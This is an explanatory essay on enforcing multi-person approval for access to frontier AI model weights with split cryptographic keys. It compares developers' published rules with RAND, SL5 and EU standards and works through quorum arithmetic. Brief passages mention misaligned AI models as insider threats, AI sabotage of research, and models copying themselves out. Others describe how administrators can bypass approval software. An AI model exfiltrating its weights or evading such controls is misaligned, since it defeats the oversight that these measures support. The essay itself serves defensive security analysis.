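# Turning institutional checks on access to frontier model weights into cryptographic quorums

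## What does it mean to lock model weights behind a cryptographic quorum?

A cryptographic quorum gives several people one piece each of a secret key, so that only certain combinations of those people can use it. AI developers write rules about who must agree before anybody copies or unlocks their strongest models, but a written rule works only if people choose to follow it. Splitting a key is meant to prevent any single employee or executive from getting around the rule. It is less clear whether the cryptographic version still achieves what the rule was meant to achieve, and that depends first on what the mathematics guarantees.

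### A huge file and a short key

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Together with the architecture, a much smaller description of how the numbers fit together, they make up the model. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) describes them as the product of expensive computing power, data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights avoids those costs, but still needs the architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

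Anyone who steals a copy of a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The developer's monitoring, filters and ability to close an abuser's account work only on its own servers. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights themselves, but anyone with a copy can undo the change with further training. The developer also can't recall a copy. By early 2024, RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Insiders are a concern as well as outsiders. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that so many teams work on building a large model that many people end up with access to its weights.

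Once a model's weights are encrypted, a developer can control access to them by controlling access to the key. In *Tessera* (2026), for example, a design for protecting weights on chips outside the data centre, the developer encrypts each model's weights under a single random 256-bit key. The encrypted file is unreadable without that key. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while the key fills only 32 bytes.

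Relying on a key also has drawbacks. The weights' size helps protect them, since RAND counts it among the features that make unauthorised copying easier to notice, and some of the measures RAND recommends cap the number of bytes that can leave a protected system. A 32-byte key is small enough to pass under any such cap. An attacker with the key still needs the encrypted file, so the developer loses nothing as long as it keeps watching that file as closely as before. The more awkward limit is that a key controls access only to encrypted copies. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways round a security system, and an attacker who finds one forgotten plaintext copy on a research server doesn't need the key.

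### Splitting the key

Somebody now has to keep the card that holds the key. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) explains why this is difficult. Encrypting the key under another key leaves that second key to protect. A single well-guarded copy can be lost through a computer failure or a sudden death, and each extra copy adds another chance of theft or betrayal.

Ordinary locks can enforce a rule such as "any six of these eleven scientists", but only with an impractical number of locks and keys. Every possible group of five must lack the key to at least one lock, which takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir instead used the fact from school geometry that it takes two points to determine a line.

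Take the number 7 as the secret, and suppose that any two of three key holders should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so that 13 counts as 2. Whoever sets up the split (cryptographers call this person the dealer) draws a random slope, say 3, and forms the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, which has the secret as its value at x = 0. The key shares are the values at the next three points:

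- f(1) = 7 + 3 = 10
- f(2) = 7 + 6 = 13 = 2
- f(3) = 7 + 9 = 16 = 5

The dealer hands out the shares f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5, then destroys the line. Because a line rises by the same amount at every step, the holders of the first two shares can calculate its value at zero: f(0) = 2·f(1) − f(2) = 2·10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The holders of the last two shares get the same result from 3·f(2) − 2·f(3) = 3·2 − 2·5 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11.

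One holder alone gets nowhere. The holder of the share 10 knows that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. But for every secret from 0 to 10 there is exactly one slope that makes this so:

| Possible secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope that fits | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value of f(2) that follows | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

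The dealer drew the slope at random, so all eleven columns are equally likely, and the holder knows exactly as much about the secret as before receiving the share. Faster computers do not help, because there is nothing to compute. (The encryption of the weights is a weaker sort of protection in this respect: it rests on the search for the key taking too long.)

The general scheme works the same way. To require k holders out of n, the dealer uses a random polynomial of degree k − 1, which any k points determine, while k − 1 points leave every secret possible. For a real key, the dealer works modulo a prime larger than any possible key, or cuts the key into blocks and shares each block separately. No share needs to be longer than the secret.

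Shamir's scheme also allows for staff changes, because the dealer can issue new shares by drawing a new line through the same secret. The line 7 + 5x, for instance, gives the shares 1, 6 and 0. An old share does not work with a new one. Combining the old 10 with the new 6 gives 2·10 − 6 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11 instead of 7. A thief therefore cannot combine a share stolen before the change with one stolen after it. But two departed executives who both kept their old shares can still compute 7. To stop them, the developer has to change the key, encrypt the weights again, and hope that nobody kept the old encrypted file.

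### Who can open and who can block

Two terms help describe rules more complicated than "any two of three". A quorum is any group of key holders whose combined shares are enough to use the key. The access structure is the full list of quorums. For three holders A, B and C and a threshold of two, the access structure consists of AB, AC, BC and ABC.

An access structure is monotone if adding people to a quorum always leaves a quorum. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, found it "hard to imagine a meaningful method of sharing a secret" without this property. If A and B can compute the key together, they can still compute it when C joins them. The rule "two executives, unless the head of safety objects" is not monotone, because adding an objector is supposed to stop the group from being a quorum. Splitting a key cannot enforce this rule; it can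 only require the head of safety's share outright.

A blocking set is a group of key holders without whom the remaining holders cannot form a quorum. Under a k-of-n rule, any n − k + 1 holders are a blocking set, so blocking takes three people under a three-of-five rule but only one if all five must agree. Shamir recognised that the choice of k and n gives a large enough majority the power to act and a large enough minority the power to block, and that giving every member a veto can paralyse the group.

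Losing shares has the same effect as withholding them. If a fire destroys the shares of a blocking set, the encrypted weights stay locked permanently. Keeping a spare copy of the whole key in a safe would prevent this, but it would make whoever can open the safe a new quorum. RAND's benchmark for its highest security level accordingly bars alternative ways of retrieving the key.

A threshold scheme checks only how many people take part, but many institutional rules also depend on who they are. Benaloh and Leichter give a small example of a rule that no threshold scheme can implement: A and B together may open the lock, as may C and D, but no other pair may. Giving some people extra shares does not help. Suppose that opening the lock takes t shares. A and B must hold at least t between them, so one of them holds at least t/2. The same is true of C and D. Together, those two people hold at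 least t shares, so an unauthorised pair can open the lock.

Other secret-sharing schemes can enforce access rules that threshold schemes cannot. Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed in 1987 that every monotone access structure has a secret-sharing scheme in which each quorum can recover the secret and every other combination of holders learns nothing about it. Benaloh and Leichter presented a simpler and more efficient method the following year, and *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing* credits both papers with the result. Even with Benaloh and Leichter's method, the number of shares makes most access structures impractical as the number of holders grows. This isn't a problem for a company with a dozen key holders. Even if the dealer made a separate split for each smallest possible quorum, no holder would carry more than 462 pieces of 32 bytes each, which is under 15 kilobytes.

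For any committee an AI developer might plausibly appoint, the mathematics can express every monotone rule exactly. If a quorum doesn't work as intended, the cause is the rule as written, the people who hold the shares, or the systems around the key.

### A split key or a piece of approval software

A company can also run a two-person rule without splitting a cryptographic key. Anthropic's 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* recommends "two-party control" for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models, and compares it with a vault that needs two people with two keys. In the system it describes, nobody has standing access to critical environments. An employee who needs access asks a coworker to approve it for a limited time, and gives a business reason. This is an approval workflow, in which software checks that the coworker has agreed and then grants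 the access itself.

An approval workflow is weaker than a vault with two locks. The vault stays shut without the second key, but the workflow software already has the power to grant access and requires a coworker's consent only because somebody programmed it to. Whoever administers the software can get access alone by changing that condition, creating a second account to approve their own request, or perhaps reading the decryption key directly from where the software stores it. RAND raises the same concern about code review, calling it critical that nobody can bypass the second approval through a built-in override such as "force submit", direct access to the files, or a software flaw. A developer can require two-person approval for the administrator's actions too, but another program then has to enforce that rule, and that program also has an administrator.

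Splitting the decryption key into shares stops this regress. While the shares are stored separately, no machine contains the whole key, so an administrator who deletes the approval rule still has only an encrypted file.

A cryptographic quorum still requires some trust in machinery. The dealer in Shamir's scheme knows the secret when splitting it. Shamir gives the example of a company that signs its cheques with a device into which any three executives insert their cards. The device assembles the signature key, signs, and destroys the key again. Shamir remarked that the device contains no secret between uses and so needs no protection against inspection, but it does need protection against tampering, since a doctored device could keep the key. Threshold decryption removes this risk. Each holder's device computes a partial result from its own share, and the partial results are combined into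 the decrypted output. As the *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* project at NIST, the US standards institute, explains, the key never has to be put back together. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited cryptographers to submit such schemes, and NIST was still hosting preview talks on the submissions in October 2026.

Unlike key shares, approval software can record a reason for access, end the access after an hour, and let an objection block it, which no monotone rule can do. Shares alone work for any purpose their holders choose. It is probably sensible to use both, so that the workflow records reasons and enforces time limits while the split key prevents the workflow's administrator from acting alone.

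### What a quorum can gate

The most direct use of a quorum is to control the release of the weights key to a serving cluster, the group of machines that runs a model for its users. *Tessera* shows how such a release works on a single chip. The developer packages the key so that only that chip can open it, and only for one approved application. A protected part of the chip checks the identity of the software requesting the key (a form of attestation), then loads the key without placing it in shared memory. If a quorum were added, the key holders would have to combine their shares before the developer could send the package. They would do this when a cluster starts up or a new model launches, because a committee can't approve every user query.

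Copying and exporting weights are less frequent but more consequential. RAND recommends that every deliberate copy of the full weights, such as one made to equip a new data centre, require fresh approval from several people, including a senior executive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the highest of RAND's five security levels, calls for keeping weights inside isolated enclaves and using encrypted physical media for any transfer that exceeds the enclaves' outbound limit. A split key fits this arrangement well because the file is unreadable in transit and the destination can decrypt it only if the quorum approves.

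A quorum could also control which code can access the weights. RAND gives the example of a program that reads a single weight by its position in the file, which looks harmless but could be run enough times to extract them all. RAND therefore recommends that at least two people approve any update to sensitive code, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows only authorised software to run inside the enclaves. The split key would be a signing key, as with Shamir's cheques. A quorum would sign each program, and the machines would run only signed programs.

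That last protection is weaker. An encrypted file stays unreadable without a quorum's shares, whatever anybody does to the computers around it. But a machine keeps out unsigned programs only while it checks signatures, and a person who can switch off the check doesn't need a quorum. This is why there is interest in tamper-resistant hardware. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted leaders from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*, and those leaders put a tamper-resistant module for model weights, which somebody still has to design and build, among the ten most important priorities in AI security.

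## Which checks on access to weights do AI developers and security standards ask for?

A split key can enforce only a rule about which people must take part before anybody uses the key. Among the rules that AI developers publish, access rules fit this description because they set who may reach a model's weights and whose agreement they need. Developers also publish decision rules, which don't fit because they set who may approve a course of action, such as training a larger model or releasing one to the public.

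An access rule translates almost directly into an access structure, because it already specifies the people and the action that requires the key. A decision rule also specifies people, but they approve a plan or a risk assessment rather than an action that requires a key.

### Anthropic's second approver

When Anthropic called for two-party control in 2023, it pointed to similar rules in manufacturing, food safety, medical devices and finance. It said that even new AI companies without large budgets could adopt the practice, and suggested that governments require it of the AI companies they buy from. Anthropic was still building the control into its own systems at the time. Anthropic's (2026) log of policy updates includes an October 2024 plan to end standing, high-privilege access to weights. In May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorization for weight access among more than 100 security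 controls protecting its new model, Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the procedure. As in the 2023 design, a coworker approves each request for time-limited access, but employees must now also prove their identity with a physical security key. The security key is not a share of a cryptographic key, and software still grants or refuses access, so this is an approval workflow. Partners that host Anthropic's models on their own machines must run equivalent controls, including access approval.

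The published rule doesn't require the second person to hold any particular post. Written as an access structure, it is "any two eligible employees", so a company with forty eligible employees would have 780 pairs who could access the weights. The rule does little to stop two friends who want to steal a model, but it makes theft much harder for a hacker who has taken over one employee's account. Anthropic's main argument for the control is that the compromise of any single account becomes less likely to expose the weights. Anthropic also values having a colleague review each request, and expects its security staff to have less to monitor because no one has standing access.

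The control is part of Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard. The standard covers employees, and a footnote divides them into "basic" insiders, who have no standing or temporary access to the systems that process weights, and "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access or can request temporary access. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope in May 2025, the month the standard took effect. The change came in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The previous wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

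Under these definitions, anyone who can request temporary access is a sophisticated insider. The second approver in the two-party procedure therefore reviews requests only from people whom the standard does not commit Anthropic to stopping. The procedure may well stop some of them anyway, but Anthropic has not claimed that it would.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change in its changelog. Anthropic had designed the standard for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That danger grows with the number of people who can use an unguarded model. Anthropic judged that a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to give many people such access. It also thought that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did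 not change the risk much. For models that can speed up AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI systems themselves.

The argument about numbers is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights, but weaker if the thief publishes them, because a single leak then gives everybody the unguarded model.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The newest version listed on its policy page, last updated on 2 December, is version 3.4, which took effect in July (Anthropic, 2026). In it, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as those of 2025 but says the specifics may change. Because Anthropic concluded that fixed lists of controls are too rigid for future models, the current policy does not require two people to approve access to weights. Its recommendations for the whole industry include controls on a company's own chief executive, but Anthropic does not promise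 to follow these recommendations unilaterally.

### RAND's levels and the SL5 draft

RAND defines its five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Level three should stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, level four the standard operations of the most capable states, and level five those states' top-priority operations. A standard that doesn't address threats from employees with access to the weights therefore seems to fall short of level three in that respect.

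RAND also wants a senior executive to be among those who approve a copy of the full weights, while Anthropic's published procedure sets no requirement for the approvers' rank.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft published by a non-profit task force in March 2026, goes further and specifies a trained and vetted role. The draft is not binding. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, though the task force notes that contributing does not imply endorsement.

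The relevant control is AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", from NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It requires an organisation to list sensitive commands and actions, each of which two authorised people must approve. The task force added that the list should focus on operations involving the protected models or the cryptographic keys that guard them. It also specified that at least one "SenL-5 custodian must participate in dual authorization for weight operations." For enforcement, it named either "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms", which split a key between people, or "multi-party authorization workflows".

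The custodians of the weights are the employees at SenL-5, the highest of five sensitivity levels for jobs. Employees at every level fill in a background questionnaire modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. Those at the top two levels are also interviewed, along with their referees. The company screens custodians again every 13 months, and they accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The drafters still doubt that a private company can vet people well enough against a capable state, and cite this as a reason for requiring a second person.

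The custodian rule converts easily into a quorum. If a developer has two custodians and three other authorised employees, seven of the ten possible pairs include a custodian and can open the weights. The two custodians can open them without anyone else, but the other three employees can't, even if they all agree. The custodians are also the smallest blocking set, because nobody can open the weights if both refuse or fall ill.

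NIST's accompanying advice is harder to apply to a split key. To reduce the risk of collusion, NIST suggests rotating the duty among the authorised people. But a key share still works after its holder rotates off duty, so the developer would have to change the key at every rotation or rely on approval software to enforce the roster. NIST also asks organisations to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person would endanger the public. An approval workflow can include an emergency exception and record who used it. With a split key, the exception would be another quorum, which would also work when there is no emergency.

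The draft applies a two-person rule to rooms as well as commands. Any system with network access to protected information must be kept in a "Red Zone", a physically hardened area. Only custodians may enter one unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Splitting a key does not help enforce this rule, which is meant to prevent anyone from being alone with the machines.

All these rules rely on counting people, but AI models can now be insiders too. The task force classes a misaligned AI model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat, but left controls designed for that threat to later versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes weight security among the measures for blocking such a model.

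### Other developers and the EU code

OpenAI has published an access rule much like Anthropic's. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), it wrote that several people must approve any grant of access to the storage that holds its research weights.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 editions, has no such rule. It matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels and leaves the choice of controls open. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) lets only a small number of experts access its most dangerous models, but doesn't require any of them to get another's agreement.

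The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has a separate set of measures against insiders. Signatories agree to run background checks on people who could obtain unreleased weights, make staff aware of insider threats, and guard against models that try to copy themselves out. They also agree to authorise each person's access explicitly. These checks apply to people individually, so a company could apparently carry out all of the measures and still let one vetted engineer open the weights alone.

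### Who decides on training and release

Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

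In one case the two officers can't decide alone. Anthropic may argue that its models add relatively little danger because other companies' models already pose the same risks, a comparison it calls marginal risk analysis. If this analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The policy doesn't define "a major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy. One of the two officers whom the extra approval would constrain therefore has a large say in whether it applies.

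A single split key can't reproduce this arrangement. If the two officers hold shares that together unlock a model for release, they can unlock it every time, even when the policy requires the board and the trust. If the split also requires shares from the board and the trust, both bodies have to take part in every routine release. Someone would have to choose which split to use for each model before encrypting it, and that person would decide whether the board had a say.

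OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives an advisory role to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders. The group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises leadership on whether release is safe enough. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework explaining how its practices fit California's AI transparency law and the EU code, but said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

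A literal translation of OpenAI's rule into an access structure would make leadership a quorum by itself. The advisory group would get no share, because leadership can go ahead without its agreement. If every quorum needed the group's share, the group could block leadership, a power that OpenAI's rule does not give it.

The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's framework requires a corporate governance body to find a model's safety case adequate before the model's general release. It names several internal councils as examples but doesn't specify which one decides, so nobody could derive a list of key holders from it.

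Training is harder to control with a cryptographic key than release is, because there are no weights to encrypt before a model's first training run. A quorum could only sign the training code, and a signature check is weaker protection than encryption.

### Rules without a named mechanism

Published rules seldom specify how they are enforced. The SL5 draft treats a split key and an approval workflow as interchangeable, so a developer could satisfy AC-3(2) without splitting a key, even though an administrator may be able to bypass the workflow alone. In its 2025 account of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do, but did not specify whether any of these exceptions applied to the second approval.

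Outsiders have little evidence about whether developers follow these checks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the new Risk Reports but pointed out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures. Such a reviewer could confirm from the records that a second person had approved every logged request for the weights. The reviewer would also have to examine the software's permissions, and who can change them, to establish that nobody could have gained access without a request.

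### What the extra approval is for

Requiring several people to agree can serve at least five purposes: stopping a lone thief, adding expert judgement, giving an independent body a veto, providing a witness, and making a decision legitimate. Which purposes a rule serves depends largely on who the additional people are.

Anthropic requires a second approver mainly to stop a lone thief, either a dishonest employee or a hacker using an honest employee's account. For this purpose, it hardly matters who the second approver is, provided the thief doesn't control them too.

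OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is meant to add expert judgement, which it can do only if its members understand the reports and have time to read them. Splitting a key among experts can guarantee that they take part but not that they read the reports, because a key holder who approves without reading anything still completes the quorum.

In the marginal-risk case, Anthropic requires approval from its board and its trust, which gives independent bodies a veto. The members' freedom to refuse matters more here than their technical knowledge. The veto is weak if the chief executive can dismiss the members or decide that the marginal-risk case does not apply.

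The SL5 draft's rule for Red Zones provides a witness, someone who must see what happens and be able to report it but need not have the power to stop the work. Key holders who contribute their shares remotely make poor witnesses because they approve an operation but don't see what the person at the machine does with the result.

Anthropic's procedure for changing its own policy serves mostly to make the changes legitimate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the trust. The board may know less about the subject than the two proposers, but its approval gives the change an authority that they can't give it themselves. A key share held by the board could represent that authority only if the board itself decided when to use it. If the directors left their share with the chief executive's office for convenience,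 every quorum would still be valid, but the chief executive would be using the board's share to approve their own proposal.

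## What does "one security officer plus two executives" require once it is written as a quorum?

Suppose an AI developer has three security officers and five executives, and requires "one security officer plus two executives" to decrypt the weights of its strongest model. The officers and the executives form two compartments, groups of key holders from which a rule requires a minimum number. The developer can split a key so that any group that meets this rule can use it and no other group can. Eight key holders can form only 256 combinations, few enough to check which groups can open the weights, which can block access, and how often one person's refusal changes the outcome. These counts assume that the eight shares belong to eight people who make their own decisions, which no way of splitting the key can guarantee.

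### Building the rule from two halves

The dealer first splits the key into two parts that add up to it, one for the officers and one for the executives. Each part is as long as the key, and a quorum needs both. Suppose the key is again 7, with arithmetic modulo 11. The dealer draws the officers' part at random, say 4, which leaves 3 for the executives' part. Every officer gets a copy of the 4.

The dealer then splits the 3 so that any two of the five executives can recover it. The dealer picks a line that equals 3 at x = 0, such as 3 + 5x, and gives the executives its values modulo 11 at x = 1 to 5, which are 8, 2, 7, 1 and 6. If the second and fourth executives agree to a request, they combine their values, 2 and 1, to get 2·2 − 1 = 3. An officer adds the 4 to get the key, 7.

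All five executives together learn only their own half, 3. The officers' half could still be any number from 0 to 10, so the key could be too. Three officers and one executive can't work out the key either, because they know the officers' half, 4, but have only one point on the executives' line.

### Thirty ways to open and six ways to block

A smallest quorum is a group that can open the weights but no longer could if any member left. Each one here has one of the three officers and one of the ten possible pairs of executives, so there are 30 smallest quorums. If larger groups are included, 182 of the 256 possible combinations of these people can open the weights.

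Access is blocked if all three officers refuse, or if four of the five executives do, since that leaves only one executive to approve. There are six of these smallest blocking sets, one of officers and five of executives. The officers can therefore veto a request only if all three refuse. If two officers object, the executives can take the request to the third, so the most permissive officer in effect sets the standard for the whole compartment.

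The developer could instead require two of the three officers. Three officers form three pairs, so that rule also has 30 smallest quorums, but any two officers could now block access. The number of quorums is therefore a poor guide to how strong a check is.

### How often one person's consent matters

The Banzhaf index measures the power of an individual member of a group. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in the 1960s to criticise weighted voting. The index counts how many of the possible combinations of other members who might agree make the member pivotal, meaning that the group is a quorum with that member but not without them.

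For each of the eight key holders, the other seven can form 128 combinations. An officer is pivotal if neither of the other officers agrees and at least two of the five executives do. Of the 32 possible combinations of executives, one is empty and five contain a single person, which leaves 26, so each officer is pivotal in 26 of the 128 combinations. An executive is pivotal if at least one officer agrees, which can happen in seven ways, and exactly one of the other four executives agrees, which can happen in four. Each executive is therefore pivotal in 28 of the 128.

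The rule singles out the security officer, yet each officer has slightly less individual power than each executive. The reason is headcount. With a single officer, the same rule gives very different figures:

| Security officers employed | Combinations in which each officer is pivotal | Combinations in which each executive is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 of 32 (81%) | 4 of 32 (13%) |
| 2 | 26 of 64 (41%) | 12 of 64 (19%) |
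| 3 | 26 of 128 (20%) | 28 of 128 (22%) |
| 4 | 26 of 256 (10%) | 60 of 256 (23%) |

A lone security officer has a veto. The officer's consent decides the outcome in 26 of the 32 possible combinations of executive votes. In the other six, fewer than two executives agree, so access is refused either way. If the developer hires a second officer to cover for holidays, neither officer has a veto, even though the rule's wording hasn't changed. Having more officers does make a permanent lockout less likely. With one officer, a single lost device can lock the weights permanently, whereas with three, all three copies of the officers' half of the key would have to be lost.

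The index treats all combinations as equally likely, as if each colleague tossed a coin. People in a company probably approve far more requests than they refuse. If every other key holder independently agrees nine times out of ten, and there are three officers, one officer's refusal decides the outcome about once in 100 requests, and one executive's about once in 278. If there were only one officer, that officer's refusal would decide it more than 99.9% of the time. Each of the three officers now has more power than an executive, but an officer with two agreeable fellow officers can still rarely block a request.

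### Why rank cannot stand in for a role

In a variant of the cheque-signing example, Shamir gives more shares to more senior people. Signing still takes three shares, but the president holds three, each vice-president two and every other executive one. Any two executives can sign if one of them is a vice-president, and the president can sign alone.

That may be sensible for cheques, if the purpose is to stop junior staff from spending money that the president is authorised to spend. But it would defeat a rule that requires a security officer's consent, because the president's shares would replace everyone else's, including the officer's. Under the two-halves construction, a president with two executive shares could open the weights with just one officer, but even a president with all five would still need the officers' half.

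A developer might hope to get the same result more simply, by giving officers and executives different numbers of ordinary shares. With three officers this is impossible. Let each officer hold s shares and each executive e, and let opening take t:

- One officer and two executives must succeed, so s + 2e is at least t.
- Five executives without an officer must fail, so 5e is less than t. Together with the first condition, this means that s is more than 3e.
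- Three officers with one executive must fail, so 3s + e is less than t. Together with the first condition, this means that e is more than 2s.

An officer would need more than three times as many shares as an executive, and an executive more than twice as many as an officer, which is impossible. Giving people in the same role different numbers of shares doesn't help, because the same contradiction then applies to the average for each role. With only one officer, weighting works if the officer holds four shares, each executive holds one, and the threshold is six.

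Simmons (1990), in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, distinguished the two kinds of rule at issue here. In a multilevel scheme, a senior person can always stand in for a junior one. If any two colonels or any three majors can launch a missile, Simmons found it inconceivable that one colonel and two majors could not. In a multiparty scheme, no party can substitute for another. Simmons's example is an action controlled by a treaty, in which each of two nations has its own control team and decides how many of the team's members must agree.

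"One security officer plus two executives" is a multiparty rule, with a team of three on one side and a team of five on the other. But companies are used to multilevel rules, under which a chief executive can usually do whatever a subordinate can. An administrator setting up the shares might therefore see no harm in giving the chief executive a copy of the officers' half. Officers and executives also work for the same employer, unlike nations that sign a treaty, which have competing interests and guard their own keys.

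### When two people hold three shares

If the head of security is one of the three officers and also one of the five executives, they hold the officers' half and one executive share, and need only one other executive to open the weights. Four pairs of people can therefore open the weights, although the rule appears to require three people. Of the 64 possible combinations of the other six key holders, 27 can open the weights only if the head of security joins them. The same count is 13 for each ordinary executive and 11 for each of the other two officers.

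Nobody has broken the rule as written, because the pair does include a security officer and two executives. Li and Wang (2008), in *Beyond Separation of Duty*, devised an algebra for stating such rules without this ambiguity. Their operator ⊗ joins requirements that different people must meet, while ⊙ joins requirements that the same person may meet. The developer could mean either of these:

- Officer ⊗ Executive ⊗ Executive: three different people.
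- Officer ⊙ (Executive ⊗ Executive): two different executives, either of whom may also be the officer.

If one person holds both roles, the split key enforces only the second. Splitting the key differently would not help, because a person with two people's shares can compute anything those two people could compute together.

Even the number of people is open to interpretation. Li and Wang pointed out that "two accountants" can mean exactly two accountants and nobody else, a group that includes at least two accountants, or a group of two or more people who are all accountants. For access to the weights, the last reading would exclude an engineer who is neither an officer nor an executive, even if a valid quorum were present. Only the "at least" reading is monotone, so it is the only one a split key can enforce.

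The custodian rule in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* avoids the double-role problem because it requires two people, including a custodian. The developer in the example could likewise write "three different people, including at least one security officer and at least two executives". That wording would make the rule clear, but the company would still have to make sure that different people held the shares.

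### What separation of duty adds to a split key

Computer scientists call the underlying principle separation of duty, which holds that a sensitive task should require at least a certain number of different people. Saltzer and Schroeder described an early version, "separation of privilege", in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one because, once it is locked, the owner can keep the keys apart and make different people or organisations responsible for them, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose the information. The lock does not give this protection if the two keys are kept together.

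*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, which Li, Tripunitara and Bizri first presented in 2004, turns the principle into a test. If a task should take at least k people, no k − 1 people may together have all the permissions it needs. For the rule about weights, k is three, so no two people may together have the officers' half and two executive shares.

Many companies would try to ensure this by declaring the two roles mutually exclusive, so that no officer can also be an executive. Li and colleagues warned against treating such a constraint as the goal itself. Whether it works depends on the permissions attached to each role, and those can change later. Suppose the developer adds a backup administrator role whose members can read stored copies of every share. The constraint still holds because no officer is an executive, but one administrator can now unlock the weights alone.

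The direct test is more reliable but can be hard to run. Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. However, the difficulty grows mainly with k, which is only three here. Eight key holders form 28 pairs, which somebody could check by hand. Finding out who belongs on the list is harder. It should include everybody who can reach a share, such as assistants, backup administrators and the people who manage the executives' laptops. Twenty people would form 190 pairs, and the developer has to repeat the check whenever anybody's access changes.

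A check that finds no problem covers only the permissions people hold at the time. Li and colleagues give the example of Bob, an employee with permission to order goods. After he places an order, the company replaces this permission with permission to authorise payments. Bob can now authorise payment for his own order, though he never had both permissions at once. The company can prevent this by cancelling unfinished orders when it changes someone's permissions, or by keeping a record of who did what.

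The same thing happens with key shares when the developer promotes a security officer to executive. The developer can take back the officer's card but can't be sure that the officer kept no copy of that half of the key. An officer who kept a copy and then receives an ordinary executive share needs only one other executive to open the weights. Splitting the same key into new halves helps only if fewer than two of the old executive shares still exist.

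The payment-card industry has faced this problem in protecting the keys that secure cardholders' PINs. Its *PIN Security Requirements* (PCI, 2021) covers the shares a custodian knew in the past as well as those they can access now. If any two of three shares form the key, a custodian who once held the first share may never receive the second or third.

That safeguard aims to prevent one person from assembling the whole key. An officer who becomes an executive still needs one other person, so *PIN Security Requirements* would not necessarily rule out the combination. A developer that wants to require three people would also have to prevent any two from assembling the key.

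The card industry also restricts reporting lines. Custodians who together could form the key must not all report directly to the same manager, and a manager and their direct reports must not make up a quorum. *PIN Security Requirements* makes an exception for organisations too small to comply.

Suppose the chief executive is one of the five executives and directly manages the other four. If the security officers also report directly to the chief executive, then the chief executive, one other executive and one officer form a quorum of a manager and two direct reports. If the officers report to the chief technology officer instead, the arrangement passes the test, because no officer reports directly to the chief executive. But the test covers only one level of management, and the chief technology officer still takes instructions from the chief executive.

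### Deputies and shared devices

Delegation can reduce the number of people needed, just as a double role can. If one assistant keeps the cards of two executives, the assistant can open the weights with any one of the three officers. If two executives store their shares in the same password vault, a hacker who breaks into it gets both shares needed for the executives' half.

WithPCI's guidance on payment-card security distinguishes split knowledge, which secret sharing provides, from dual control. Dual control requires at least two people to authenticate, and requires that nobody can use another person's password, PIN or key. Dual control depends on how people look after their cards and devices.

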